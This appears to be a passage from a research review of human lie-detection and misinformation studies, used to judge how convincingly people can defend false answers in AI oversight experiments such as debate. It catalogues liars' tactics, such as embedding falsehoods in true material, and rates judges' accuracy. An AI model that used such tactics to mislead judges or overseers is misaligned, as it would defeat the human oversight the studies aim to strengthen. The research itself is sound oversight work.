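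The example of Anna and Ben also helps show how the effect of demeanour can fit the results of Volz and colleagues. Their senders each told two truths and two lies, so a sincere manner would have made judges more accurate about a sender's truths and less accurate about the same sender's lies, leaving the sender's overall detectability unchanged. As this explanation predicts, they found that the detectability of lies and of truths differed within senders. However, Young reports that judges in this study had only a very small tendency to believe some senders more than others. This is hard to reconcile with Bond and DePaulo's conclusion that credibility matters most, unless the study's senders, who were young and similar to one another, differed less than people usually do.

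Levine suspects that unrepresentative senders explain some surprising findings by other researchers. Stel and colleagues (2020) reported that people made to feel distrustful judged truth tellers to be *more* deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. They attributed this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine replies that behaviours such as blinking and looking away are too weakly related to honesty to cause so large a reversal, but that a small set of mismatched senders could. This remains a conjecture because he did not show that their senders were mismatched. Ruling it out would require repeating the experiment with many more senders.

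### How many liars an experiment needs

The median experiment in Bond and DePaulo's earlier meta-analysis had 16 senders, and some had only one. Adding a sender takes more work than adding a judge. Each sender may have to go through an hour-long scenario alone before lying or telling the truth, and someone then has to edit the recording, while a roomful of judges can watch it together. Researchers who want a more reliable result therefore tend to add judges.

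Levine, Daiku and Masip tested whether that works. A computer drew a set of judges and a set of senders at random from their 50 participants, reusing people where it needed more than 50. It took one judgment for each pair, calculated the average accuracy, and repeated this 20,000 times for each combination of number of judges and number of senders. Every combination averaged about 55%, so using few senders did not bias the results. The combinations differed in how far a single simulated experiment tended to fall from the average. The table shows this distance for experiments with 1,000 judgments in total.

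| Senders | Judges | Standard deviation of measured accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 |

With one sender and 1,000 judges, a result of 45% or 65% would not be especially surprising. Going from 100 judges to 1,000 only reduces the standard deviation from 7.7 points to 6.0, because the extra judges measure the same sender more precisely. With one judge and 1,000 senders, the standard deviation is 2.8 points.

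Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend at least 20 senders and 50 judges to keep results within 10 points of the average. They would distrust an unusual result based on only a few senders or on fewer than 500 judgments. Their advice is firmer for accuracy than for truth bias. In their data, judges varied slightly more in how often they answered "truth" (a standard deviation of 9 points) than senders did in how often they were judged truthful (8 points), so for truth bias the number of judges mattered at least as much as the number of senders. This too differs from Bond and DePaulo's finding about credibility.

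Unusual senders can also distort a comparison between two methods. In one experiment by ten Brinke and colleagues (2014), indirect measures of suspicion beat chance by 0.32 standard deviations, while direct verdicts fell 0.23 below it. Direct verdicts beat chance by about 0.40 in the literature as a whole, so Levine argues that the gap came from unusually poor direct verdicts rather than unusually good indirect measures. He says the cause could be chance or unusual senders, such as honest people whose social anxiety makes them look dishonest.

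Oversight experiments have often relied on small groups too. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for answers, slightly fewer than the median number of senders in lie-detection research. The recommendation of 20 senders can't simply be applied to oversight experiments, because it comes from people giving short answers about themselves, with nobody contradicting them. Lie-detection experiments also don't measure how much people differ in their ability to defend a false answer against evidence. If people differ more in that ability than in demeanour, 20 would be too few.

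Experimenters can remove one source of error by having each person argue for true and false answers equally often, as in the balanced version of Anna and Ben. A generally believable person then helps both sides. Balancing doesn't correct for people who argue well for true answers and badly for false ones. A researcher who recruits only such people will measure high accuracy. Adding enough judges will make that figure look very precise, but it won't show how a better liar would have done.

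## What liars do, and how they fare when they have something to win

Most senders in these experiments lied because an experimenter told them to. Some critics say this is following instructions rather than lying. If people lie much better when they choose to lie, have practice, stand to gain or face a live audience, then the experiments measured weak liars. An oversight researcher could then find stronger ones by recruiting differently.

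### How people build a lie

People who lie about an event rarely invent all of it. Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, cite research in which criminal offenders named staying close to the truth and not giving away information among their main strategies. A man who left a friend's house for an hour to break into a car can describe the meal, the film and the journey home accurately, and leave out the hour. Most of his account then comes from real memory and has the kind of detail an honest account would have.

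Liars who say too little look uncooperative, but an interviewer can easily disprove a false claim to have paid by card in a particular café. Liars therefore tend to offer details that nobody can verify, such as a walk alone in the park. Interviewers who use the Verifiability Approach exploit this habit by assessing how much of an account can be checked.

Liars also differ from truth tellers in what they say. In the experiments that Vrij and colleagues pooled, truth tellers mentioned more complications, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at a different entrance (a difference of 0.51 to 0.62 standard deviations). Liars relied more on common knowledge, such as that everybody dressed up because the party had an Oscars theme (0.40 to 0.46). They also made more excuses for saying little, such as that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe (0.37 to 0.50). All the senders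 had some incentive to take part, so a reward doesn't remove these differences. But they all spoke to an interviewer, and someone who can write and revise an account might avoid these habits.

Lies may also be harder to detect when they are mixed with truth. Deeb, Evans and Vrij (2023), in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, describe an Italian experiment by Caso and colleagues in which true accounts had significantly more complications than outright lies, but not significantly more than lies embedded in a true story. Earlier British research had a different result, so this is uncertain.

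Deeb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dunbar and colleagues that is closer to arguing for a false answer. People met online in groups of four or five to discuss job candidates, and two members of each group had to recommend someone with a poor CV. Those two members' speech was more complex than that of the honest members. Someone promoting a weak candidate probably has more to explain away than a liar describing an evening out, who can keep the story simple.

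### The effort of lying

*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reviews an experiment the three had published a year earlier, in which 51 adults played a game in groups of five or six. The players first said whether they agreed with ten statements, such as that smoking should be banned in all public places. On each turn, one player picked up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then argued for a real or pretended opinion for about 20 seconds while the others judged whether it was real. The most credible speaker and the best judge each won £50.

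Players took 6.5 seconds on average to start a lie and 4.6 seconds to start a true statement. They also reported more mental effort, guilt and anxiety when lying. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, repeated the game with 75 people and again found a delay (5.5 seconds against 4.1). Lies were also shorter than true statements (17 seconds against 22), although players were asked to speak for 20 to 30 seconds. People whose lies were harder to spot tended to show a smaller delay, though the correlation was only 0.24.

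The extra effort did little to expose the liars. Judges were right 54.1% of the time in the first experiment and 51.5% in the second, which is not significantly better than guessing. So accuracy with a live audience and a cash prize was about the same as it was for recorded students.

Liars can also adapt to their audience. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* reports a game in which speakers chose when to lie. The results suggest that their speech and gestures reflected what they thought listeners would expect of a liar, as well as the strain of inventing something.

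### People who say they lie well

Verigin and colleagues asked 194 people online to rate from 1 to 10 how good they were at getting away with lies. Sixty-eight gave themselves at least 8, and 51 gave themselves 3 or less. Those who rated themselves higher reported telling more lies, mostly to friends and colleagues, and more white lies and exaggerations. Six participants accounted for 38.5% of all the lies reported for the previous day, or about 20 each, while 39% of participants reported none.

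Participants also ticked the tactics they used from a list.

| Tactic | Self-rated good liars | Self-rated poor liars |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding the lie in a true story | 65% | 26% |
| Telling a plausible story | 63% | 33% |
| Keeping it clear and simple | 63% | 39% |
| Giving details nobody can check | 52% | 24% |
| Matching the type of detail in the true parts | 47% | 24% |
| Being vague or avoiding details | 31% | 55% |
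| Inventing everything | 9% | 4% |

The survey can't show that these tactics work, because nobody tested whether the self-rated good liars were good at lying. They may think they are because they mostly tell small lies that nobody checks. The differences between the groups are also less certain than the table suggests. When participants described their strategies in their own words, before they saw the list, the groups gave much the same answers, except that some poor liars said they had no strategy.

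Only some of the tactics would help an adversary in an oversight study. Embedding a falsehood in true material would help, and the writer who used genuine quotations to defend the wrong answer about Si Pond did something similar. Uncheckable details help little when the other side can consult the same story. Vagueness is risky in a debate because an opponent can point out what the liar has avoided.

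### Good liars, good judges and dark personalities

In the first group game, players who were better at spotting lies were also harder to catch when they lied. The correlation between a player's accuracy as a judge and detectability as a sender was −0.35, and in the repetition it was −0.47. One skill would therefore account for about 12% of the variation in the other in the first experiment and 22% in the second. Wright and colleagues call this a "deception-general" ability. Two earlier studies, which didn't let liars and judges interact, had found no link between the two skills.

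The result is hard to reconcile with Bond and DePaulo's conclusion that judges barely differ in skill, since a skill that hardly varies can't predict much. The evidence is also limited to ten groups in the first experiment and fifteen in the second. The players in each group judged one another, so their scores are not fully independent.

Researchers have had little success in predicting who lies well. In the first game, neither intelligence nor empathy was related to performance. In the second, researchers measured the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which people often associate with skill at deceiving others. None of the three traits was related to skill at lying or at detecting lies. Earlier studies of Machiavellianism had mixed results, and a meta-analysis found no advantage. Psychopaths rate their own ability to deceive higher than other people rate theirs,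 but the few studies that tested this ability give little reason to believe them.

Two other traits were correlated with performance. People who found lying more acceptable told lies that were harder to distinguish from their truths (a correlation of 0.25), and people prone to self-deception were less credible overall. But Wright and colleagues correlated five traits with four measures of performance, and about one of those 20 correlations would be significant by chance alone. They suggest that people who accept lying do it more often and so get more practice, which is plausible, but they didn't measure practice. Another possible explanation is that people who accept lying feel less guilt and anxiety, but the players' own reports gave this little support.

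### Lying for money

Economists usually let people decide whether to lie, and pay them if the lie works. Belot and van de Ven (2016) argue in *How private is private information?* that instructing people to lie may distort the results, because it forces poor liars to tell lies they would normally avoid.

In Amsterdam, 310 students played a trading game, half of them as sellers and half as buyers. Each seller secretly drew a red or a black card, then met a buyer face to face and recommended a colour. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, while the buyer earned €20 only by choosing the colour of the card. A seller with a red card could be honest and still profit, but one with a black card had to lie or hope that the buyer would ignore the advice. Sellers with black cards told the truth about 11% of the time.

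When sellers recommended red, buyers chose it 62% of the time if the recommendation was true and 50% of the time if it was a lie. If true and false recommendations were equally common, buyers would be right 56% of the time. Some buyers may have chosen red without believing the seller, because choosing it guaranteed that at least one of the pair would be paid. If so, the 50% figure overstates how convincing the lies were.

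Buyers did no better when they had 90 seconds to question the seller. It also made no clear difference when, for some participants, the cards stood for holiday packages, which gave buyer and seller more to talk about. Neither buyers nor sellers got steadily better or worse over the 20 rounds, though they had little chance to learn because they got no results until the end. People who often played poker were no better at lying or at catching lies.

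The game also provides a check on the survey of self-described good liars. Sellers rated their own ability to deceive, and these ratings did not predict whom buyers believed. Some sellers did seem to have a real advantage, since sellers' success in the first ten rounds correlated at 0.24 with their success in the next ten, compared with 0.02 for buyers. This is consistent with the finding that senders differ from one another more than judges do, and it counts against the idea of a general ability that covers both roles.

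Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies*, gave liars more to invent. Senders had 30 seconds on camera to describe a news story, once while looking at a real headline and photograph from the *New York Times* and once while looking at a blank screen. They could admit that the screen was blank, but they earned $10 if they convinced a viewer that they were seeing real news. Of the 42 videos made in front of a blank screen, 38 contained a made-up story. In 17 of those, the story resembled real news, which is another way of staying close to the truth.

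Viewers earned money for correct judgments but did little better than chance. They were right about 50% to 51% of the time with the first ten senders, and 53% with the other 42. They tended to believe the wordier videos, which were more often false. Truth tellers usually give more detail. The pattern probably reversed here because honest senders had only a headline and a picture to describe, while liars could add whatever they liked. When independent raters picked the most interesting of eight videos, half of them false, they chose a lie 61% of the time.

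The table compares these experiments with the average for laboratory research.

| Experiment | Who decided to lie | Reward for being believed | Lies believed | Truths believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo's average | Usually the experimenter | Varied | 53% | 61% |
| Wright and colleagues, first group game | The experimenter | Chance of £50 | 43% | 51% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 42 senders | The sender | $10 | 48% | 55% |
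| Belot and van de Ven | The sender | €20 | 50% | 62% |

People who chose to lie, or who lied for money, were believed no more often than the usual laboratory liar. The gap between truths and lies hardly changed either, except in the trading game, where it was somewhat larger. The tasks and judges differ too much for a precise comparison, but a large advantage from choice or reward should still be visible.

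One reason may be that people who have something to gain from being believed look less honest even when they are telling the truth, as Bond and DePaulo found. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, compares them to Desdemona, whose fear that Othello will not believe her makes her look guilty. In the trading game and the group game, judges also knew that speakers would profit from being believed, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

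Whether the experimenter approved a lie doesn't seem to matter much either. Wright and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which smiling was the only cue that differed between approved and unapproved lies.

### When the believable people choose to lie

The best evidence that liars do better when they can choose whether to lie comes from a tax experiment in *Deception choice and self-selection* (Konrad, Lohse and Qari, 2014). Participants reported a taxable income and decided whether to understate it. Those who did risked being exposed by an audit and fined. Other students then watched videos of the participants and judged who had lied.

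An earlier version of the paper, *Deception Detection and the Role of Self-Selection*, reports that the students were right in significantly less than half of their 9,240 judgments. They did even worse when the experiment put more pressure on poor liars to stay honest. People whom others saw as honest were more likely to understate their income, and they seemed to know how they came across. This resembles the case in which Anna, who is more believable than Ben, does the lying, except that nobody assigned the roles in this experiment.

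Choice therefore gave the group of liars an advantage without making anyone better at lying. The advantage was small, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy describe the judges as only slightly worse than chance. It would disappear in an oversight study that assigns false answers at random, because unconvincing people would have to lie as often as convincing ones. Researchers could recover some of it by testing recruits first and giving the false answers to the people judges tend to believe.

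### Lies among allies in Diplomacy

Players of the board game Diplomacy choose whether to lie, interact with the people they lie to and, if they play regularly, have long practice. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but the rules don't force them to keep their promises. Any player may lie to any other at any time, whereas Mafia, another game that researchers use to study deception, assigns the role of liar to some players.

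For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from 12 games of Diplomacy between members of the game's community. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Recipients missed most of the lies. A computer model that used the conversation and the balance of power in the game predicted lies nearly as well as the recipients did.

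These players rarely lied. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later analysis of the same games, drew a sample of 1,000 messages that contained 80 lies, so a recipient who believed every message would have been right 92% of the time. Lies about moves, which matter most for winning, made up less than 1.7% of all messages.

The labels also leave out some of the most skilful deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that some top players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue. It also separates lies from broken commitments. For example, if Germany sincerely promises to help England, later decides to attack, and then apologises for having typed the wrong order, the apology is a lie but the promise was not.

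The low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that experienced players are more convincing than students when they lie. Recipients had good reason to trust a partner who had been honest in dozens of earlier messages, and they would have missed most lies by believing nearly everything. A Diplomacy player can build that trust and save the lie for the turn when it wins the most territory, whereas an adversary in an oversight study gets the false answer from the experimenter and has to defend it to a judge who knows someone may be lying.

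## Written misinformation and how often readers believe it

Unlike a speaker, someone who lies in writing can hesitate unseen and delete an implausible detail before anyone reads it. But readers can reread a text and compare it with what they already know. Research on false news, fake reviews and encyclopaedia hoaxes shows how often readers believe such falsehoods when they have to judge them mainly by their content.

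### True and false news

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combines data from 67 publications in which people rated the accuracy of true and false news. The data cover 194,438 participants in 40 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and 2,167 news items. Most experiments showed only headlines, some with a picture and the opening lines, as in a Facebook post. The false items came mainly from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

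The analysis uses two measures. If readers accept a share $a_T$ of the true stories and a share $a_F$ of the false ones, then

$$\text{discernment} = a_T - a_F \qquad \text{scepticism bias} = (1 - a_T) - a_F$$

Readers who accept 60% of true stories and 20% of false ones have a discernment of 40 percentage points. They wrongly reject 40% of the true stories and wrongly accept 20% of the false ones, so their scepticism bias is 20 points. A positive bias means that readers reject true news more often than they accept false news.

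Participants could tell true news from false, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations on average. True news was rated higher in 298 of the 303 comparisons. Participants also had a smaller scepticism bias, of 0.32 standard deviations. Where Pfänder and Altay had data on individuals, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, and 59% showed a scepticism bias.

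On a scale from 0 to 1, readers gave true news an average rating of about 0.60 and false news about 0.36. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's data believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. The comparison is rough because the first pair of figures are average ratings and the second are shares of statements believed. But it suggests that people accept true news about as readily as true statements by strangers, and reject false news much more often than strangers' lies.

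*Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News* (2022), however, reports that participants correctly identified 54% of real articles and 52% of fake ones, which is close to guessing.

### Why readers doubt news and trust speakers

Truth bias is reasonable in conversation, where most of what people say is true. Pfänder and Altay point out that people trust journalists less, and news on social media less still. In line with this, participants were more sceptical of headlines shown with a picture and opening lines than of headlines shown alone. Participants had no clear bias about news that suited their own political side, but they were much too sceptical of news that suited the other side. They could tell true from false about equally well for both kinds of news.

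Readers are better at spotting falsehoods than judges of spoken lies, probably because false news has stronger cues. It tends to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted than true news. These features attract attention but make a story less believable. A student describing an invented car accident has no reason to make it sensational, and the judge knows nothing about the student's life that might contradict it. A reader who sees a startling claim about a famous politician can at least ask why no other outlet has reported it.

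### Fake hotel reviews

When a text describes a private experience, readers lose that advantage. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, a dollar each to write a fake hotel review. Each writer received the name and website of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a favourable, realistic review written as if by a customer. They spent eight minutes on average and wrote about 116 words. The researchers compared these reviews with 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor, leaving out first-time reviewers, whose posts were more likely to be fake.

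Three student volunteers judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the most accurate student did significantly better than guessing. On average they accepted 70% of the fakes and 84% of the genuine reviews, a strong truth bias. When Ott and colleagues told judges in advance how many reviews were fake, the bias shrank but accuracy stayed about the same.

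Fake negative reviews may be slightly harder to write convincingly than fake positive ones. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that in a later extension of the same collection, people were right about 61% of negative reviews and 57% of positive ones. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports an accuracy of 50.8% when a language model wrote the fakes.

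The students missed cues that were in the text. A statistical classifier, trained on the words and word pairs in other reviews, was almost 90% accurate on hotels it had not seen. Genuine reviewers wrote more about the bathroom, the floor, the location and whether something was small. Someone writing a fake review from a website can easily praise the luxury but may not know that the bathroom is cramped. The fake reviews had more superlatives, more uses of "I" and more mentions of things outside the hotel, such as a husband, a vacation or a business trip. Ott and colleagues suspect that the writers talked about themselves to seem more credible.

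These cues may not apply to more experienced writers. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, used similar methods on reviews that the website Yelp had filtered out as suspicious. Language was less useful for identifying these than it had been for the crowdworkers' reviews, while the reviewers' behaviour on the site was very informative. People who fake reviews commercially may therefore be harder to detect from their wording. But Yelp keeps its method secret, and if its filter relies mainly on behaviour, we would expect behaviour to predict its choices.

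### News stories written to order

In *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave each of 240 Mechanical Turk workers a short news item and asked them to write a false version of about the same length. They told the workers to imitate a journalist's style and avoid anything unrealistic. One item reported that Nintendo's new Switch console would cost $299. The worker who rewrote it gave an introductory price of $99, limited to 250,000 consoles, and urged readers to "rush out and get yours today".

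Two volunteers judged all 480 items and were right 71% and 70% of the time, well above the students who judged hotel reviews. The best classifier reached 78%, so the volunteers missed fewer of the available cues than the students did. With only two or three readers in each experiment, some of the difference could be due to chance or individual ability. But one would also expect a difference if the tasks call for different skills. The reviewers only had to sound like hotel guests, while the news writers had to invent a public event that fitted what readers knew about prices, companies and the way journalists write.

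The same two volunteers also judged 200 celebrity stories, half of them false, from tabloids and entertainment websites. They were right 80% and 77% of the time. Professional gossip writers seem to have produced less believable falsehoods than amateurs who had been told to be realistic, but the topics and lengths differed, so the comparison provides little evidence about skill. It does suggest that writers who need readers to click on a story may not try very hard to make it believable.

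### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

A Wikipedia hoax is an article about something that does not exist. The article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, was so elaborate that Wikipedia's editors gave it "good article" status, which it kept for about five years. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted.

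Trusted volunteers check new articles, and editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check and 92% within a day. A hoax that got through the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month, and about 1% of all the hoaxes lasted more than a year. Kumar and colleagues counted 301 hoaxes, about one in seventy, as successful, meaning they lasted at least a month and had at least five views a day.

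They then tested whether ordinary readers could recognise 64 of the successful hoaxes. Each reader saw a hoax beside a genuine article and had to pick out the hoax without searching the web. Across 3,200 judgments, readers were right 66% of the time. Because readers had to choose one of the two, a general readiness to believe could not help the liar, as in debate. Comparing two texts is also usually easier than judging one alone, so the 66% does not prove that hoaxes are less convincing than fake hotel reviews.

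Readers tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links, although the hoaxes were, if anything, longer. The hoaxes that fooled most people were about 2.7 times as long as the ones that were easiest to spot, and their subjects sounded ordinary. Only a third of judgments about an invented Malaysian television channel were right, compared with 96% for the hoax "Mama Mo Yeah". The researchers had matched the hoaxes and genuine articles for length, links and formatting, so readers who did better than chance were probably relying on the articles' content.

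A classifier was right about 86% of the same pairs, but mostly because it had information that readers lacked, such as how long the author had been registered and whether other articles had already mentioned the subject. When it could use only length, links and formatting, it scored 47%. *Hoaxpedia* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) provides better evidence that readers miss cues. It compares 311 hoaxes with genuine articles on similar subjects and finds almost identical sentence length, word length and reading difficulty. Language models trained on the full text could still find many of the hoaxes, scoring about 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of hoaxes caught with the share of flagged articles that were hoaxes. So hoaxers imitate encyclopaedic style very well, but the content of their articles still differs in some way.

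### Falsehoods with planted support

Outside sources are harder to imitate than style. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) found that hoaxes have fewer links to other websites than comparable articles do, since a hoaxer would have to create the pages to link to. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, it did not find that hoaxes were longer, but it used a different sample.

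Some hoaxers do create support for their hoaxes. When another Wikipedia article mentioned the subject of a successful hoax before the hoax article was created, the first mention had been added less than an hour earlier in 24% of cases, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Users who were not logged in made 45% of these first mentions for hoaxes and 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers.

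Supporting material can also mislead readers who try to check a story. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), Americans judged popular articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In one experiment, 1,010 people judged a false or misleading article, searched online and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had believed it corrected their answer. The researchers suggest this happens because a search about a fresh falsehood often turns up other unreliable sites repeating it, before anyone has published a correction.

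An adversary arguing about a fixed short story can't add supporting evidence to it, so results from the open web may overstate how well people could overcome evidence in such an experiment.

### Which falsehoods get studied

Researchers rarely study a random sample of what people write. Fact-checkers review only a minority of false stories, usually ones that have already attracted attention. The 64 hoaxes that readers judged had outlasted thousands of others. Treating such texts as typical would overstate how convincing an average writer's falsehoods are.

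News stories, though, succeeded in attracting attention, which is different from being believed. False stories that have been fact-checked may also be unusually easy to recognise as false, perhaps because fact-checkers choose clearly false claims or because participants had already seen the corrections. Three publications in the meta-analysis took headlines directly from news outlets as they appeared, instead of from fact-checkers' lists. Pfänder and Altay report that readers in these studies were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief. Results from one of the three, by Aslett and colleagues, imply that people who did not search online rated about a third of the false articles as true.

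The hoax data also leave out some successful hoaxes, because an article enters the data only when somebody catches it. When Kumar and colleagues ran their classifier over all of Wikipedia, it found an almost seven-year-old article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur.

Headline experiments also limit the writer to about a dozen words, which leaves no room to answer a reader's doubts. The writer of a full article can explain why the claim sounds odd, and a debater can respond to the judge's actual objection. But readers have less to go on too. *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* notes that a headline contains only a limited number of the cues that people would find in the full text. It is therefore unclear whether longer texts would favour the writer or the reader. The meta-analysis can't settle this, and it also excludes most studies that used false stories invented for the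 experiment.

### Believing, sharing and changing an attitude

In some experiments, participants judge whether a story is accurate, while in others they say whether they would share it. Someone may share a story about a politician's secret affair because it is funny, without believing it, or may believe it and tell nobody. Reading ten true but one-sided articles may also lead someone to dislike the politician without giving them a false belief.

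A falsehood can therefore spread widely even if few of its readers believe it. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that people may be less careful when they browse than when an experimenter asks them about accuracy. The judge in an oversight study knows that the task is to decide what is true, so the relevant evidence comes from experiments on belief. Shares and page views are of little use for predicting how such a judge would decide.

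### Ordinary writers, skilled writers and surviving hoaxes

The table lists the experiments in which readers judged full texts and half the texts were false.

| Falsehoods | Writers | Reader's task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Ott and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | Judge one text | 53–62% |
| Short news items (Pérez-Rosas and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | Judge one text | 70–71% |
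| Celebrity news (Pérez-Rosas and colleagues) | Tabloid and entertainment writers | Judge one text | 77–80% |
| Successful hoaxes (Kumar and colleagues) | Wikipedia hoaxers | Choose between two texts | 66% |

Ordinary writers can produce a convincing false account of an experience, such as a hotel stay, in a few minutes for very little money. They do worse when the claim has to fit facts that readers partly know, as invented news does. An adversary's task is usually closer to inventing news.

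Much less is known about skilled writers. The tabloid writers were professionals, but they were competing for attention. Commercial review writers probably try to be believed, and the Yelp results are slight evidence that they are better at it. But those results come from classifiers, not human readers. A proper test would pay good writers according to how many readers believed them and give them time to revise.

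The surviving hoaxes show that a few people can write falsehoods that last for years and fool a third of readers even in a direct comparison. They don't show how many people could do it on request. Some hoaxes may have lasted because hardly anyone read them, and the hoaxers could choose subjects that nobody would look into. An adversary in an oversight study can't choose the subject, and a recruit's single attempt is unlikely to match the best of several thousand.

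## Oversight experiments in which people did the lying

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups of researchers recruited people to defend false answers in oversight experiments, usually against an opponent who had read the same material. The recruits' success depended heavily on whether they had an opponent and whether that opponent could cite a text.

### Written arguments that cancelled out

Parrish and colleagues, whose writers produced the arguments about Si Pond, received applications from 112 freelancers. Of these, 24 completed a paid test in which they read a story and wrote ten arguments about it, and the best 14 were hired. A writer earned 10 cents for each judge who accepted a right answer and 50 cents for each who accepted a wrong one. Five judges saw each argument at this stage, so a lie that convinced all of them earned $2.50. The writers learned which answer was right only after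 the judges had voted, so they had to work out from the story whether they were lying.

In the main experiment, 194 online workers answered questions in three conditions. In the first, they had only the story, which they could search for 90 seconds. In the second, they also saw quotations picked out by the two writers, and in the third, they saw the writers' arguments as well. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most plausible of the wrong options. On those questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the arguments too. The quotations helped even though half of them came from writers defending a wrong answer, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

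The false arguments may have been as persuasive as the true ones, or judges may have paid little attention to either. Both explanations have some support. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. But judges chose an answer slightly more often when its argument was longer, by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, and the false arguments were about as long as the true ones.

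These writers never saw each other's work, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a false argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. They hired new writers (the paper gives both 10 and 12) and paid them 75 cents for each judge who accepted the wrong answer or abstained, and 20 cents for each who accepted the right one. Between two rounds of work, writers could see how many judges each rebuttal had convinced. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a trial and had up to five minutes for each decision.

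In one of the stories, a ship traps its human passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The first writer to defend the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that the masters want to study the passengers. The writer attacking the right answer called it deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent, and quoted a line about rabbits in a snare.

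The table shows what judges decided after both rounds. Under one payment scheme, their best choice was to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, and under the other the threshold was 75%.

| Best to abstain below | What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
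| 75% | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Story, quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy under either scheme. If anything, judges who read them did slightly worse when they had little reason to abstain.

Four of the researchers also scored every argument from four randomly chosen stories on a scale of 1 to 10, where 10 meant that they couldn't think of a better one. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. So the liars did nearly as well as the truth-tellers at first but fell further behind when they had to answer someone. Parrish and colleagues warn that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so raters can more easily imagine a different false argument and mark down the one they are reading. The scores for lies could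 also be too high, because the raters could compare a lie only with the lies they thought of themselves.

The questions fell into two groups. When one answer was plainly false, the writer defending it had to lie or take facts out of context, and was at a strong disadvantage. When the question called for interpretation, such as what mood a story has, the two sides were closer, but the "wrong" answer was sometimes fairly reasonable. Some of the liars may therefore have succeeded because the answer they were defending was reasonable.

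Poor lying can't be the reason debate failed to help in these experiments, because better liars would have made the arguments even less useful to the judge.

### University debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues thought judges in the earlier experiments might have learned enough from skimming the story to disregard the arguments. In their study, the judge saw only short passages of the story, which the debaters quoted and the software marked as genuine. A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop.

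Nineteen people took part, both as debaters and as judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They worked on the study for up to seven months in 2023 and met regularly to go over debates that had gone wrong. They therefore had far more practice and feedback than participants in a typical lie-detection experiment.

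Their reward for lying well was a place on a leaderboard. If the judge finally gave the debater's answer a probability of $p$, the debater scored

$$S = \log_2 p$$

and debaters tried to get the highest average, with separate rankings for right and wrong answers. A liar who left the judge undecided scored −1, and one who left the judge 98% sure of the truth scored −5.6.

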